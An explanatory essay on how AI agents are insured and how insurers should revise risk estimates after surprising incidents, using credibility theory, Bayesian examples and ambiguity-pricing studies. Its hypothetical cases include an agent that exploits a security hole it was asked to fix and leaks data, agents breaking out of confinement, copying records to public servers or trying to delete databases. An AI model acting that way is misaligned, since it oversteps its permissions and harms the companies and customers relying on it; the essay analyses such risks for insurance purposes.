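# How surprising incidents change the insurance of AI agents

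## What makes an AI agent insurable?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as running code, sending messages or making purchases. A company that uses an agent may owe money if the agent does harm, and companies generally want insurers to cover that risk, as insurers already do for fires and lawsuits. A risk is insurable when private insurers will offer useful cover for it at a price that buyers will pay. It is still unclear whether AI agents meet that test, partly because insurers wrote most business policies before agents existed, and partly because agents keep doing things that few insurers had factored into their prices.

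*As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a company gives an agent access to its network to fix security holes. The agent exploits one of the holes, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. If the data are customers' records, the company has to notify the customers, hire investigators and lawyers, and perhaps fight a lawsuit. It may be unclear which policy covers these costs, because no hacker broke in and the company deliberately gave the agent its initial access.

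### Four policies and the gaps between them

Cyber insurance is the natural candidate. It covers the costs of a security failure: forensic work, legal bills, system recovery, ransom payments and income lost while systems are down. Most cyber policies, however, require a specific security event to have caused the loss. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the usual triggers are a security incident or a personal data breach. The data-breach trigger probably helps here, since the records did get out, regardless of who released them. But if the policy requires *unauthorised access*, the insurer could argue that there was none, because the company authorised the agent. Serene Davis, global head of cyber at the insurer QBE, said in a statement carried by Claims Journal that losses stay within a cyber policy when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. The insurer and the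 company could still disagree about whether this leak was a conventional cyber incident.

Professional liability insurance covers claims that a firm's services were faulty, and technology errors and omissions insurance (tech E&O) is the version for technology products and services. If a software company's agent leaks a client's data while doing work for that client, tech E&O may apply. It may not apply if a retailer's agent causes harm while patching the retailer's own servers, because the retailer has sold no technology. Ropes & Gray adds that most of the policy wording assumes a human decision-maker and may not clearly extend to a system that acts with no human input at the time of the error.

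General liability insurance covers bodily injury, property damage and certain "personal and advertising" injuries, such as defamation. A leaked address causes neither bodily injury nor property damage. Directors' and officers' insurance protects a company's leaders against lawsuits over their decisions, such as a shareholder suit alleging that the board deployed an agent without supervision. It may well cover that lawsuit, but it does not pay for notifying the customers about the leak.

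Small changes in the facts also change the answer. If an agent pays a fake invoice but leaks no data, the company may need a crime policy. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies, adapts a chart by the broker Aon that sets 14 AI perils against eight types of policy. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), the think tank CSIS counts only 13 of the 112 combinations where the chart shows cover as available and another 9 where it is limited. CSIS treats this as evidence that insurers are retreating, which seems too strong, because Aon's original dates from 2023 and many of the gaps are between policies and perils they were never meant to cover, such as directors' insurance and product recalls.

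Gaps between policies matter when one event falls under several of them. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* uses the term "gap risk" for the case where each policy covers part of a loss and none covers the whole. It adds that cover usually depends much more on how the plaintiff frames the claim than on what the technology did. For example, a plaintiff could present the same leak as a privacy breach, a faulty service or a failure of oversight. The insurer Chubb also warns of overlap, where one incident triggers several policies and leads to a dispute over which of them should pay.

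The company also can't count on recovering the money from whoever built the model. OpenAI's standard business terms, which CSIS quotes, cap its liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes writes that the customer would probably blame the developer, who would reply that the customer misconfigured the agent or gave it too much access.

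### Silent and affirmative cover

If one of these older policies does pay, the insurer probably did not intend it to. Insurers call this silent cover. The policy neither names the risk nor excludes it, so whether it pays depends on its general wording. Affirmative cover names the risk and promises to pay for it.

Most cover for agents today is probably silent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures agents, estimated in 2026 that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may be in conventional policies. As Rosanes notes, AIUC has an interest in the growth of specialist cover, which is some reason to doubt the exact figure. But specialist AI policies are still few and small, so it is plausible that most of the exposure is in conventional ones.

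Silent cover creates problems for both the insurer and the buyer. The insurer carries a risk for which it collected no premium. The buyer may discover only after a loss that the insurer reads the policy differently, or may assume that it has no cover and never file a claim that would have succeeded. In the survey by Jia and colleagues, more than 60% of medium and large firms believed that their existing insurance already covered risks from generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). Some of them are surely right, but that may change because exclusions are spreading. Affirmative cover can also be narrower than silent cover because, according to Fenwick, an endorsement (a form that changes the terms of a standard policy) may limit protection to the scenarios it lists.

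### What goes into a premium

Suppose the insurer decides to cover the agent knowingly. What should it charge? The starting point is the expected loss, meaning the average that the insurer would pay if it could run the same year many times over. If the agent has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss in a year, and otherwise causes none, the expected loss is $10,000. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

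The premium also has to cover the broker's commission, the underwriter's time and the cost of handling claims, which might total $4,000. The insurer must hold capital for years with more claims than usual, and the investors who supply it want a return. If the policy ties up $10,000 of capital and the investors want 10%, that adds $1,000. The insurer also charges for uncertainty, because the 1% is itself a guess. If that charge is $3,000, the premium comes to $18,000.

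In this example, the uncertainty charge is too small to make up for a bad guess about the chance of a loss. If the true chance is 2%, the expected loss alone is $20,000, so the insurer loses money on the average policy even before paying the broker.

The insurer can also change what the $18,000 premium buys. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay, and the deductible is the part of each loss that the company pays first. With a $50,000 deductible and a $1 million limit above it, a $1.3 million leak costs the insurer $1 million and the company $300,000. A sub-limit sets a lower limit for one kind of loss, and an exclusion removes a kind of loss from the policy.

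Business policies usually run for a year, so insurers can regularly revise their terms. An insurer that learns something alarming will mostly honour its existing contracts and change the terms of each one at renewal. The premium may stay the same, but if a company still pays $18,000 and its new policy caps AI losses at $100,000, the price of its cover has in effect risen steeply. *Repricing* therefore means any change in premium, wording, conditions or limits that follows new information about a risk.

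Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, to pass on part of their losses. The economists Cutler and Zeckhauser describe its purpose as moving concentrated risks to those best able to bear them. Reinsurance raises capacity, the total amount of cover that insurers are willing to sell, but it also makes insurers depend on their reinsurers' opinions. If a reinsurer refuses to share losses from AI agents, the insurer has to keep those losses or stop selling the cover.

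### Berliner's nine criteria

The $18,000 premium depended on convenient assumptions, above all that someone could estimate the 1% and the $1 million. In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for judging whether a risk suits private insurance. The Geneva Association's *The Value of Insurance in a Changing Risk Landscape* (2023) sorts them into actuarial, market and societal groups. In 2025 Jia and colleagues applied the criteria to generative AI, rating each green, yellow or red, where red means that the risk violates the criterion under traditional insurance models.

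| Criterion | What an insurable risk needs | Generative AI, in the judgement of Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss (actuarial) | Losses that are independent and predictable in bulk | Hard to assess without systematic validation of the AI |
| Maximum possible loss (actuarial) | A worst case that the insurer can survive | **Fails.** Bad code could disrupt services on a huge scale |
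| Average loss (actuarial) | A moderate cost per event | **Fails.** Fines and reputational damage could be large |
| Loss frequency (actuarial) | Enough similar losses to estimate a rate | Little data now, probably enough in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry (actuarial) | An insurer that knows roughly what the buyer knows | **Fails.** Insurers struggle to verify risks and controls |
| Premiums (market) | A price that covers costs and that buyers can afford | Extra charges for uncertainty may strain small firms |
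| Cover limits (market) | Limits high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy (societal) | Cover that fits society's values | Harmful or biased output may reduce acceptance |
| Legal permissibility (societal) | Cover that the law allows | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

Jia and colleagues single out these three failures in their own summary. (CSIS gives two conflicting tallies of the same assessment, one of which lists loss frequency in place of average loss.) Jia and colleagues call their assessment inherently subjective and offer it as a basis for discussion. It is also not quite consistent. All the red marks are for actuarial criteria, yet the comparison of generative AI with older predictive systems finds the greatest weakening in the market and societal criteria. The assessment covers generative AI in general. It discusses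 agents in a one-page box by Christoph Krieg of the insurance software firm Peak3, who expects autonomous action to make it harder to trace the cause of a loss and decide who is liable.

For agents, the trouble with average loss may come partly from grouping different kinds of loss together. CSIS illustrate the problem with losses ranging from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada paid over a chatbot's bad advice, through the $25 million the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. These losses had different causes, although CSIS attribute them all to systems that confidently generate false content. Criminals used the deepfake on purpose, and the copyright settlement was not about a false answer to a customer. No underwriter would pool a customer-service agent with a copyright dispute at an AI developer. An insurer that covered one kind of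 agent doing one kind of job would face a narrower range of losses, but would also have fewer cases to learn from.

A lack of loss data does not necessarily make AI agents uninsurable. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that every new risk starts without a loss history, and that AI is easier to test than most because an insurer can pay people to attack a live system and see what happens. Trout gives the example of nuclear insurers in the 1970s, who had very little data but estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which proved to be the right order of magnitude. The latest government estimate at the time was one in 20,000. (Trout now works at AIUC, but did the research before joining.) Trout does accept that the pace of change is a concern. A reactor stays roughly the same for decades, whereas last year's losses may come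 from agents that nobody runs any more.

### What the insurer cannot see

Information asymmetry produces two problems. The first is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. A company that requires an employee to approve every change its agent makes to a customer database may drop that slow, annoying step once an insurer would pay for the agent's mistakes. Deductibles exist partly to discourage this by leaving the company with some of the loss.

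Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest buyers to seek the most cover when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. Suppose half of all companies supervise their agents well and have a 0.5% chance each year of a $1 million loss, while the other half are careless and have a 1.5% chance. An insurer that cannot distinguish them must charge everyone the average expected loss of $10,000, plus costs. The careful companies expect to lose only $5,000 a year, so many of them will decline. As the careless ones stay, the average expected loss rises towards $15,000 and the insurer has to raise the premium.

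Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people with a say in their firms' insurance, all at firms that already used generative AI. Over 90% wanted cover for it, and demand was higher among heavy users and among firms that had suffered severe failures. Jia and colleagues interpret this as possible adverse selection, but it is equally plausible that firms with more to lose buy more insurance. Heavy use is a problem for insurers only if they cannot detect it and reflect it in the premium.

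In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents firms in the London insurance market, ran an opinion survey on AI risks because the market had no underwriting or claims data to consult. The survey found, in a passage CSIS quotes, that underwriters were collecting little information on how their customers use AI. CSIS calls this information asymmetry the most fundamental of the market's failures and argues that all the others become easier to repair once insurers can verify what companies are doing. Verification would probably help with prices and limits, but much less with the maximum possible loss, because an insurer could know everything about each of its customers and still go bankrupt if they all failed on the same day.

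### One model, many policies

Accumulation is the build-up of losses across many policies from one shared cause. Suppose an insurer sells the earlier policy to 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the actual total will usually be fairly close to that, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about $3 million. Now suppose that all 1,000 agents run on the same model, and that losses can only come from a flaw in that model that affects every company at once. The expected total is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year, so the standard deviation is about $100 million.

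Reality lies somewhere in between, and it does not take much correlation to do damage. For *n* policies, each with probability *p* of a loss of size *L*, and a correlation *ρ* between any two of them, the standard deviation of the total is *L* × √(*n* *p* (1 − *p*) (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)). With the numbers above:

| Correlation between any two policies | Standard deviation of the yearly total |
|---|---|
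| 0 | $3.1 million |
| 0.01 | $10.4 million |
| 0.1 | $31.6 million |
| 1 | $99.5 million |

A correlation of one hundredth, which nobody would notice by comparing two companies, more than triples the spread.

A shared flaw raises the premium because the insurer must hold more capital. With independent losses, $10,000 of capital per policy gives the insurer $10 million in reserve, enough for all but one or two years in a thousand. With one shared flaw, it would need about $990 million to pay every claim in the bad year. At a 10% return, that capital costs $99,000 per policy, and the premium for $1 million of cover rises from $18,000 to about $116,000. A large insurer's premium would rise less, since the same capital can also back its hurricane and motor policies. Even so, few companies would pay several times their expected loss, so the insurer's practical choices are to sell fewer policies,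 lower the limits or buy reinsurance. Reinsurance helps only if the reinsurer does not already cover the same flaw for many other insurers.

Nobody has measured how correlated agents are. CSIS points out that a handful of models now run inside thousands of unrelated companies, and compares the danger to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when one faulty piece of security software hit many firms at once. It also quotes Kevin Kalinich of Aon, who said that insurers cannot afford a single AI provider's mistake that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". But companies give their agents different tools and permissions. A flaw that makes an agent delete files does no harm at a firm whose agent can only read them. So a correlation of 1 is surely too pessimistic, but judging by the table, an insurer could be in trouble at a correlation well below 1.

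Accumulation also makes claims less useful as evidence for correcting an insurer's prices. With 1,000 independent policies, the insurer would expect about ten claims a year if the true chance is 1% and about twenty if it is 2%, so a single year is quite informative. If one shared flaw causes all the claims, the probability of twenty years without a claim would be 82% at a 1% annual chance and 67% at 2%. Such a period would barely help the insurer tell the two apart, and almost everything it could learn from claims would have to come from the first bad year.

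## How far should one incident move an insurer's estimate of risk?

When the first serious claim from an AI agent arrives, the insurer already has an estimate of the risk, even if it was little more than a guess. The insurer now has to decide how much weight the new claim deserves. Actuaries call that weight *credibility*. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 25* (2013), which guides American actuaries, defines it as the predictive value that an actuary attaches to a particular set of data. The basic formula is a weighted average:

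new estimate = *Z* × (what the insurer has just observed) + (1 − *Z*) × (what it believed before)

*Z*, the credibility of the new data, lies between 0 and 1. Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, give the example of a driver who had three accidents in five years, or 0.6 a year, in a population where the average is 0.2. The driver may be careless or merely unlucky, so the best forecast is probably between the two rates. With a *Z* of 0.25, the forecast would be 0.3 accidents a year.

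The classical method sets *Z* by the number of claims. A common standard gives the data full weight once there are 1,082 claims, because the observed frequency then has a 90% chance of being within 5% of the true one. With fewer claims, *Z* is √(*n*/1,082), where *n* is the number of claims. A single claim therefore gets a weight of about 3%.

That 3% would be the same whether the actuary had forty years of data on house fires or had made up the prior estimate last week. Mayerson, in *A Bayesian View of Credibility*, complained that actuaries using this method had never faced the question "How much confidence do I have in the current rate?" The remedy is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Bailey had already connected it to the actuaries' formula in *Credibility Procedures*. With Bayes' rule, the actuary assigns a probability to each possible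 rate, and a narrower spread means more confidence. In Mayerson's calculation, an estimated accident rate of 10% counts for as much as 3,597 observations if its standard deviation is half a percentage point, but only 222 if it is two points.

### One event in a new line and in a mature one

Insurers often assume that events arrive at random at some steady but unknown rate (a Poisson process) and describe their beliefs about that rate with a gamma distribution. A Gamma(*a*, *b*) belief has a mean of *a*/*b*, and it works like a memory of *a* events in *b* policy-years, where a policy-year is one policy in force for one year. If the insurer then sees *x* events in *n* policy-years, it adds them to the memory:

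Gamma(*a*, *b*) becomes Gamma(*a* + *x*, *b* + *n*), with a mean of (*a* + *x*)/(*b* + *n*)

Compare a new line of business, such as cover for AI agents, with a mature one. Both insurers expect 0.002 events per policy-year, or one in 500. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| | New line | Mature line |
|---|---|---|
| Prior belief | Gamma(0.2, 100) | Gamma(200, 100,000) |
| Expected events per policy-year | 0.002 | 0.002 |
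| Standard deviation of that belief | 0.0045 | 0.00014 |
| After one event in 100 policy-years | 1.2/200 = 0.006 | 201/100,100 = 0.002008 |
| Change | Triples | Rises by 0.4% |
| After no event in 100 policy-years | 0.2/200 = 0.001 | 200/100,100 = 0.001998 |
| Change | Halves | Falls by 0.1% |

The weighted average gives the same answers. Mayerson shows that in this model *Z* = *n*/(*n* + *k*), where *k* is the prior mean divided by the prior variance, which equals *b* here. In the new line *Z* is 100/200, so the insurer gives equal weight to the observed rate of 0.01 and the old estimate of 0.002, and gets 0.006. In the mature line *Z* is about 0.001. The classical method would have raised both estimates by about 12%, far too little for the new line and too much for the mature one.

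So an insurer that triples its estimate after one claim isn't necessarily overreacting. But the same rule requires it to halve the estimate after 100 policy-years without a claim, which has an 87% chance of happening in the new line. The possible revised estimates, weighted by how likely each is, average out to the original estimate, a property Mahler and Dean call *balance*. An insurer that raises its estimate after every incident and never lowers it after a year without one will eventually overcharge.

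Years without an incident do not bring the estimate to zero either. *Predicting events, when they haven't happened yet* (2015) recounts how an insurer in the 1950s asked the actuary Longley-Cook to price the risk of a mid-air collision between two planes, when he knew only that there had been none in the previous five years. With so little data, the answer depends almost entirely on the starting assumption. Someone who starts by treating every annual probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely would, after those five years, put the chance of a collision in the next year at one in seven. Someone who starts at one in 100, as confident in that figure as if it came from 100 years of data, would put it at one in 105.

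### When an incident reveals a capability

The gamma model suits another claim of a familiar kind, such as one caused by an agent misreading an invoice. It is less suitable when an agent does something the insurer thought agents could not do, because the insurer's past experience may have come entirely from agents that could not do it.

Suppose the insurer has two hypotheses about an agent. If the agent is *capable* of, say, breaking out of the system that confines it, it will cause 0.05 serious events a year on average. If it is *not capable*, other causes will still lead to 0.0005 a year. The insurer thinks there is a 2% chance that the agent is capable. A serious event then happens in the policy's first year.

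| Hypothesis | Belief before | Chance of exactly one event in the year | Belief × chance | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 2% | 4.76% | 0.095% | 66% |
| Not capable | 98% | 0.05% | 0.049% | 34% |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of the two products. Before the event, the expected rate was 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.0005, or about 0.0015 a year. Afterwards it is about 0.033, or 22 times as high. If each event costs $1 million, the expected yearly loss rises from about $1,500 to about $33,000.

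The event moves the estimate so much because it is nearly 100 times more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. In the extreme case, an observation is impossible under some hypotheses. Mahler and Dean illustrate this with 100 dice, of which 60 have four sides, 30 have six and 10 have eight. A friend picks one at random, rolls it and reports the number, and you have to estimate the next roll of the same die. Before the first roll, the best estimate is 3. If the friend rolls a 3, it falls slightly to 2.85, because a four-sided die has become more likely. If the friend rolls a 7, the die must have eight sides, so the estimate jumps to 4.5. The weighted-average formula gives just 3.69, because it adjusts only for the 7 being a somewhat high number and not for the fact that 90 of the dice can't roll a 7.

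The size of the jump depends heavily on what the insurer believed beforehand:

| Prior belief that the agent is capable | Belief after one event | Expected events a year, before | Expected events a year, after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | None |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 9-fold |
| 2% | 66% | 0.0015 | 0.033 | 22-fold |
| 20% | 96% | 0.010 | 0.048 | 4.6-fold |
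| 50% | 99% | 0.025 | 0.049 | 2-fold |

Two insurers could therefore both reason perfectly about the same incident and change their prices by very different amounts. The insurer that gave the capability a 50% chance barely needs to change its prices because it was already charging for most of the risk. A small change may be a sign of good underwriting, while a very large one usually means the insurer had some suspicion of the capability but charged very little for the risk.

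The top row is more troubling. If the insurer gave the capability no probability at all, its estimate does not change. Mahler and Dean note that a Bayesian estimate always stays within the range of the analyst's initial hypotheses. Similarly, Mayerson notes that no amount of data will make actuaries who choose a very narrow prior give it up entirely. In practice, an underwriter who had never thought of the capability would conclude that the list of hypotheses was wrong and write a new one rather than keep the estimate of 0.0005, but Bayes' rule provides no method for doing that. The Actuarial Standards Board tells actuaries to use professional judgment when they have no relevant experience, which is sensible but gives them little specific guidance.

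### What else an incident can teach

So far the incident has only changed the estimated frequency of losses. A premium also depends on several other quantities, and one event can change some of them without changing the rest. Suppose a shipping company's agent copies the customer database to a public server, and nobody notices for six weeks.

An insurer can learn something about severity from the cost of the claim, but a single claim is a poor basis for estimating the average. By Mahler and Dean's formulas, an actuary who wants a 95% chance of being within 5% of the truth needs 1,537 claims to estimate frequency, and 13,833 to estimate the average claim size if the standard deviation of claim sizes is three times their mean. A single claim can be much more informative about the worst case. If the leak costs $40 million, any underwriter who had assumed a maximum of $10 million was wrong.

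The investigation may also show whether the cause lies in the company or in the model. If an engineer gave the agent the wrong permissions, the insurer learns mostly about that company and others with equally lax controls. If the model tends to copy files to wherever it can write, every policyholder that uses it has the same problem. The insurer might then keep its estimate of the average loss but still need much more capital, because many policyholders could have losses at once (accumulation).

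The leak's six-week duration also matters, because an insurer might have assumed that companies would catch a misbehaving agent within a day. If the agent exposes 1,000 records a day, a 42-day leak exposes 42,000 records instead of 1,000. The insurer would have underestimated every future incident that is equally hard to spot by the same factor. It could respond by making monitoring a condition of coverage, without changing the premium.

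Finally, a court may decide who has to pay for the leak. If it holds the company liable and not the model's developer, the insurer would expect to pay more on the company's policy, even if nobody's view of how the agent behaves has changed. Air Canada lost very little money in its chatbot case, but the ruling showed other companies that they could owe money for what their chatbots tell customers.

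### Near misses

A near miss is an incident that could have caused a serious loss but did not. It produces no claim, so it never enters the claims data. An insurer can still learn more from a near miss than from a large claim, because how much an event should change a risk estimate depends on how much more likely the event is under one hypothesis than under another, which may have nothing to do with its cost.

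Suppose an agent breaks out of its confined system, reaches a server with customers' medical records and happens to leave them alone, so the loss is zero. If such a break-out is 100 times as likely when the agent is capable as when it isn't, the insurer's belief that the agent is capable should rise from 2% to 67%. Now suppose an employee approves a fake $5 million invoice that an agent had put in the payment queue. This is a large claim, but if it is equally likely whether or not the agent is capable, the belief should stay at 2%, though the insurer may have to revise its figures for invoice fraud.

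Near misses are also probably more common than losses. If a capable agent has one serious loss every 20 policy-years on average, and nine near misses for each loss, an insurer that counts both will wait an average of two policy-years for its first sign of trouble, instead of the 20 it would wait if it counted only losses.

A near miss should not always raise an insurer's estimate of expected loss. Much depends on whether a safeguard or luck prevented the loss. If an agent tries to delete a database and the company's access controls stop it, the insurer learns that agents attempt such things and that the controls work. For a company with the same controls, the second lesson could outweigh the first.

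### Reasons to update less

The 22-fold increase came from one event in a single policy-year. Insurers usually hear about an incident because it was surprising enough for someone to publicise, while nobody reports the thousands of agents that worked without trouble that day. If all of those agents run on the same model, the insurer has to count their uneventful service as evidence too.

One event in 20 policy-years raises the 2% belief that the agents are capable to 43%, compared with 66% after one event in a single policy-year. One event in 93 policy-years leaves it at 2%, because capable agents should have caused four or five events by then. One event in 200 policy-years is strong evidence that the agents are not capable. For a model that 1,000 companies use, 93 policy-years pass in about five weeks, so a lone incident in the week of the model's release is much more alarming than a lone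 incident six months later. But companies may have kept other incidents quiet, and if the flaw needs a rare trigger that would affect everyone at once, weeks without an incident at 1,000 companies are not 1,000 separate pieces of evidence.

Many revelations about agents come from tests in which researchers may have removed safeguards or told the agent to pursue its goal at any cost. The Actuarial Standards Board says actuaries should not use outside data whose characteristics differ from those of the risk in question, unless they can adjust for the difference. For agents, it helps to separate evidence of what they can do from evidence of how often they do it. A test might prove that an agent can break out of its confines, while ordinary customers' agents would do so only 0.005 times a year. The insurer's estimate should then rise from 0.0015 to about 0.005, which is still far below 0.033.

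The developer may have already fixed the flaw. If the insurer thinks there is an 80% chance that the fix removes the capability altogether, its belief that the capability is present falls from 66% to about 13%, and the expected rate falls to 0.007, which is still nearly five times the rate before the incident. A fix has to be very reliable before the insurer can go back to its old price, and finding one flaw may be a reason to suspect others.

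The replacement of the model behind an incident is a weaker reason to discount the incident than it first appears. Actuaries give more weight to recent experience, and Mayerson observes that accident rates change over time, so an incident with a retired model may be weak evidence about its successor. But a new model also makes the quiet years less relevant. Suppose the insurer with the mature Gamma(200, 100,000) belief decides that experience with older agents should count only a hundredth as much for the new ones. Its belief becomes Gamma(2, 1,000), and one event in 100 policy-years now raises the estimate by 36%, where it previously raised it by 0.4%. A newer model can also probably do most of what the old one could. A developer can correct a bug in the next version, but an ability to find and exploit security holes will probably carry over or improve.

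### How underwriters price what they do not know

These calculations concern the expected rate, but premiums also depend on how sure the underwriter is of that rate. An incident may leave the best estimate unchanged yet cause experts to disagree about whether it is reliable. Researchers call a probability *ambiguous* when the data are too sparse to establish it or the experts disagree, and several experiments have measured how much more insurers charge for ambiguous risks.

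For *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992) mailed a survey to 1,165 professional actuaries, and 469 answered. Each actuary had to imagine advising a computer maker on the price of a one-year warranty for a part that cost $100 to repair. Some read that experts had tested the part and agreed on its chance of failure. Others read that the experts disagreed, and were told to treat the same number as their best estimate but to have no confidence in it. Hogarth and Kunreuther also varied the chance of failure, the number of computers, and whether the parts would fail independently or all together because of a shared manufacturing flaw.

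The table gives the expected loss as an average share of the price that the actuaries quoted, so a lower figure means a higher price:

| | Experts agree | Experts disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Parts fail independently | 85% | 56% |
| All parts fail together | 60% | 36% |

At 85%, the actuary charges about $1.18 for each dollar of expected loss, and at 36%, about $2.78. Six actuaries refused to insure at all. Five of them had received the version in which the experts disagreed and all the parts would fail together, which is also the version most like a flaw in a widely used AI model.

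The bottom row is hard to reconcile with standard economic theory. If all the parts fail together, the insurer is in effect making one large bet. When one expert puts the chance of losing at 10% and an equally credible one puts it at 30%, the combined estimate is 20%, the same as if both had said 20%. An insurer that follows expected utility theory would charge the same in both cases, however much it dislikes risk. The actuaries charged much more when the experts disagreed. They also added proportionally more for rare events. The expected loss was 72% of the price when the chance of failure was one in ten, and 49% when it was one in 1,000.

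Most of the actuaries who wrote their reasoning on the form began with the expected loss, and many then raised it by a round factor. One multiplied by 100/70 for a 1% chance of a loss and by 100/80 for a 65% chance, without explaining either number. Dietz and Niehoerster (2019) write that insurers seem to rely on simple rules of thumb to load their premiums for ambiguity.

Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, report a survey of underwriters, the people who actually decide whether to offer a policy. One scenario was a leaking underground storage tank with the same odds as the agent behind the $18,000 premium: a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, or $10,000 on average. The underwriters were supposed to leave out expenses and profit. Their average premiums were:

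| | Size of loss known | Size of loss uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on the probability | $17,500 | $24,400 |
| Experts disagree on the probability | $27,000 | $32,300 |

An incident that only started a dispute about the 1% figure would thus have raised the premium by 54%. The $3,000 uncertainty charge in the earlier example looks modest by comparison. However, only 43 of the 190 companies that Kunreuther and colleagues approached took part, and only 32 underwriters priced the tank.

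A later experiment found a smaller effect. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 people at American insurers to price home cover for flood, hurricane and fire losses of $100,000 each. Premiums were lowest when two modelling firms agreed on a 1% chance of loss. They were 25% higher on average when both firms gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, and 30% higher when one firm said 0.5% and the other 2%. The difference between those two kinds of ambiguity was not statistically significant.

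Aversion to ambiguity may not explain all of that increase. The ordinary average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer that simply averaged the two figures would charge 25% more. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this and still found an effect, but they set the average expected loss at $1,125 instead of $1,250, so their correction was too small. The median premiums rose by 50% or more, which suggests that many of the insurers also charged extra for the ambiguity itself.

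Training does not seem to remove the aversion to unknown odds. In *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti had 84 actuaries at a congress in Berlin and 125 university students bet on the colour of a card drawn from a deck whose composition they either knew or did not. The actuaries avoided the unknown decks as much as the students did. Students who disliked the unknown decks also tended to struggle with complicated but known probabilities. The actuaries showed no such link, and Bosetti concludes in *Risk Experts Are Just As Afraid of the Unknown As Everyone Else* that their aversion resembles a preference more than a mistake in calculation.

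Insurers have good reasons to charge more when a probability is ambiguous. One is the *winner's curse*. Suppose the true expected loss is $10,000 a year and five insurers estimate it at $6,000, $8,000, $10,000, $12,000 and $14,000. The estimates are right on average, but if each insurer charges what it estimates, the buyer will choose the cheapest policy, and that insurer can expect to lose $4,000 a year. The wider the spread of estimates, the more each insurer should add to its price to protect itself. Another reason is the need to avoid bankruptcy. *Ambiguity and insurance* models an insurer that maximises profit while keeping its probability of ruin low across a range of estimates. It finds general conditions under which a more ambiguous set of policies requires at least as much capital as a less ambiguous one, which tends to raise the premium.

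Other reasons have more to do with how insurance companies work. Managers may be more cautious than shareholders would like, because a manager may lose a career if the company goes bankrupt, while a shareholder with many investments loses only one of them. Insurers may also count the same worry twice. The actuary adds a margin for ambiguity and passes the figure to an underwriter, who may add another without knowing about the first. If each adds 25%, the premium rises by 56%. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that actuaries disclose their adjustments to underwriters, which would be easy to do.

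These experiments don't show that insurers always overcharge after an incident. The participants priced hypothetical risks with no competitors to undercut them, and none of the experiments asked them to reprice a risk after an incident. Competition can lead insurers to charge too little. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that people who doubt insurers can make customers safer point to cases where insurers underpriced a risk to win market share.

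Insurers sometimes respond to ambiguity by refusing cover. Kunreuther and colleagues also surveyed reinsurance underwriters and, because only 9% replied, interviewed some of them. The preliminary results suggested that reinsurers would usually still write a policy, perhaps at a higher price, if experts disagreed about the probability or the risk was unfamiliar. They tended to refuse at any price if they suspected that "there is something you don't know that could make a difference". A newly revealed capability could easily create that suspicion, since an underwriter who has just missed one important possibility has reason to wonder what else they missed. A reinsurer might therefore withdraw from a risk even if the best estimate of the expected loss has risen only slightly.

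## What happened to cover after Hurricane Andrew and 11 September?

Hurricane Andrew struck south Florida on 24 August 1992, and terrorists destroyed the World Trade Center in New York on 11 September 2001. Both events cost insurers far more than most of them had thought possible. These insurers were repricing real policies and had to consider regulators, competitors and reinsurers, unlike the actuaries and underwriters in the experiments.

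### Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew cost insurers about $15.5 billion, according to AIR Worldwide's *25 Years Later*. People in the industry had come to believe that a hurricane could cost them at most $7 billion, Insurance & Technology reports. That belief grew out of a lucky period in which no major hurricane reached Florida for 17 years and Hurricane Hugo, which hit South Carolina in 1989, cost insurers only $4 billion. PropertyCasualty360's *Are insurers prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016) argues that Hugo made companies more complacent when it should have made them more cautious.

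Meanwhile, people kept building on the coast. *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance* (Froot and O'Connell, 1999) uses loss data in which the damage from a catastrophe of a given size grows by about 5% a year on top of inflation, largely because people were moving to places like Florida. At that rate, the same storm would do about 2.3 times as much damage after 17 years. Insurers missed this because they estimated catastrophe losses from their premiums and did not track what they had insured or where. Reinsurers mostly saw totals for whole states, and a broker told *Business Insurance* that county-level data would have been extremely detailed for the time.

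The industry was also slow to accept the size of the losses after the storm had passed. Within hours of landfall AIR, a firm that sells computer models of catastrophes, estimated that losses could reach $13 billion. Churney and Ma (2012), both of AIR, recall that insurers were sceptical, though the firm has a commercial interest in telling this story. About three weeks later, The Christian Science Monitor's *Hurricane Iniki Adds to Burden Of US Insurers* (1992) still put losses at $7.8 billion, half the eventual total.

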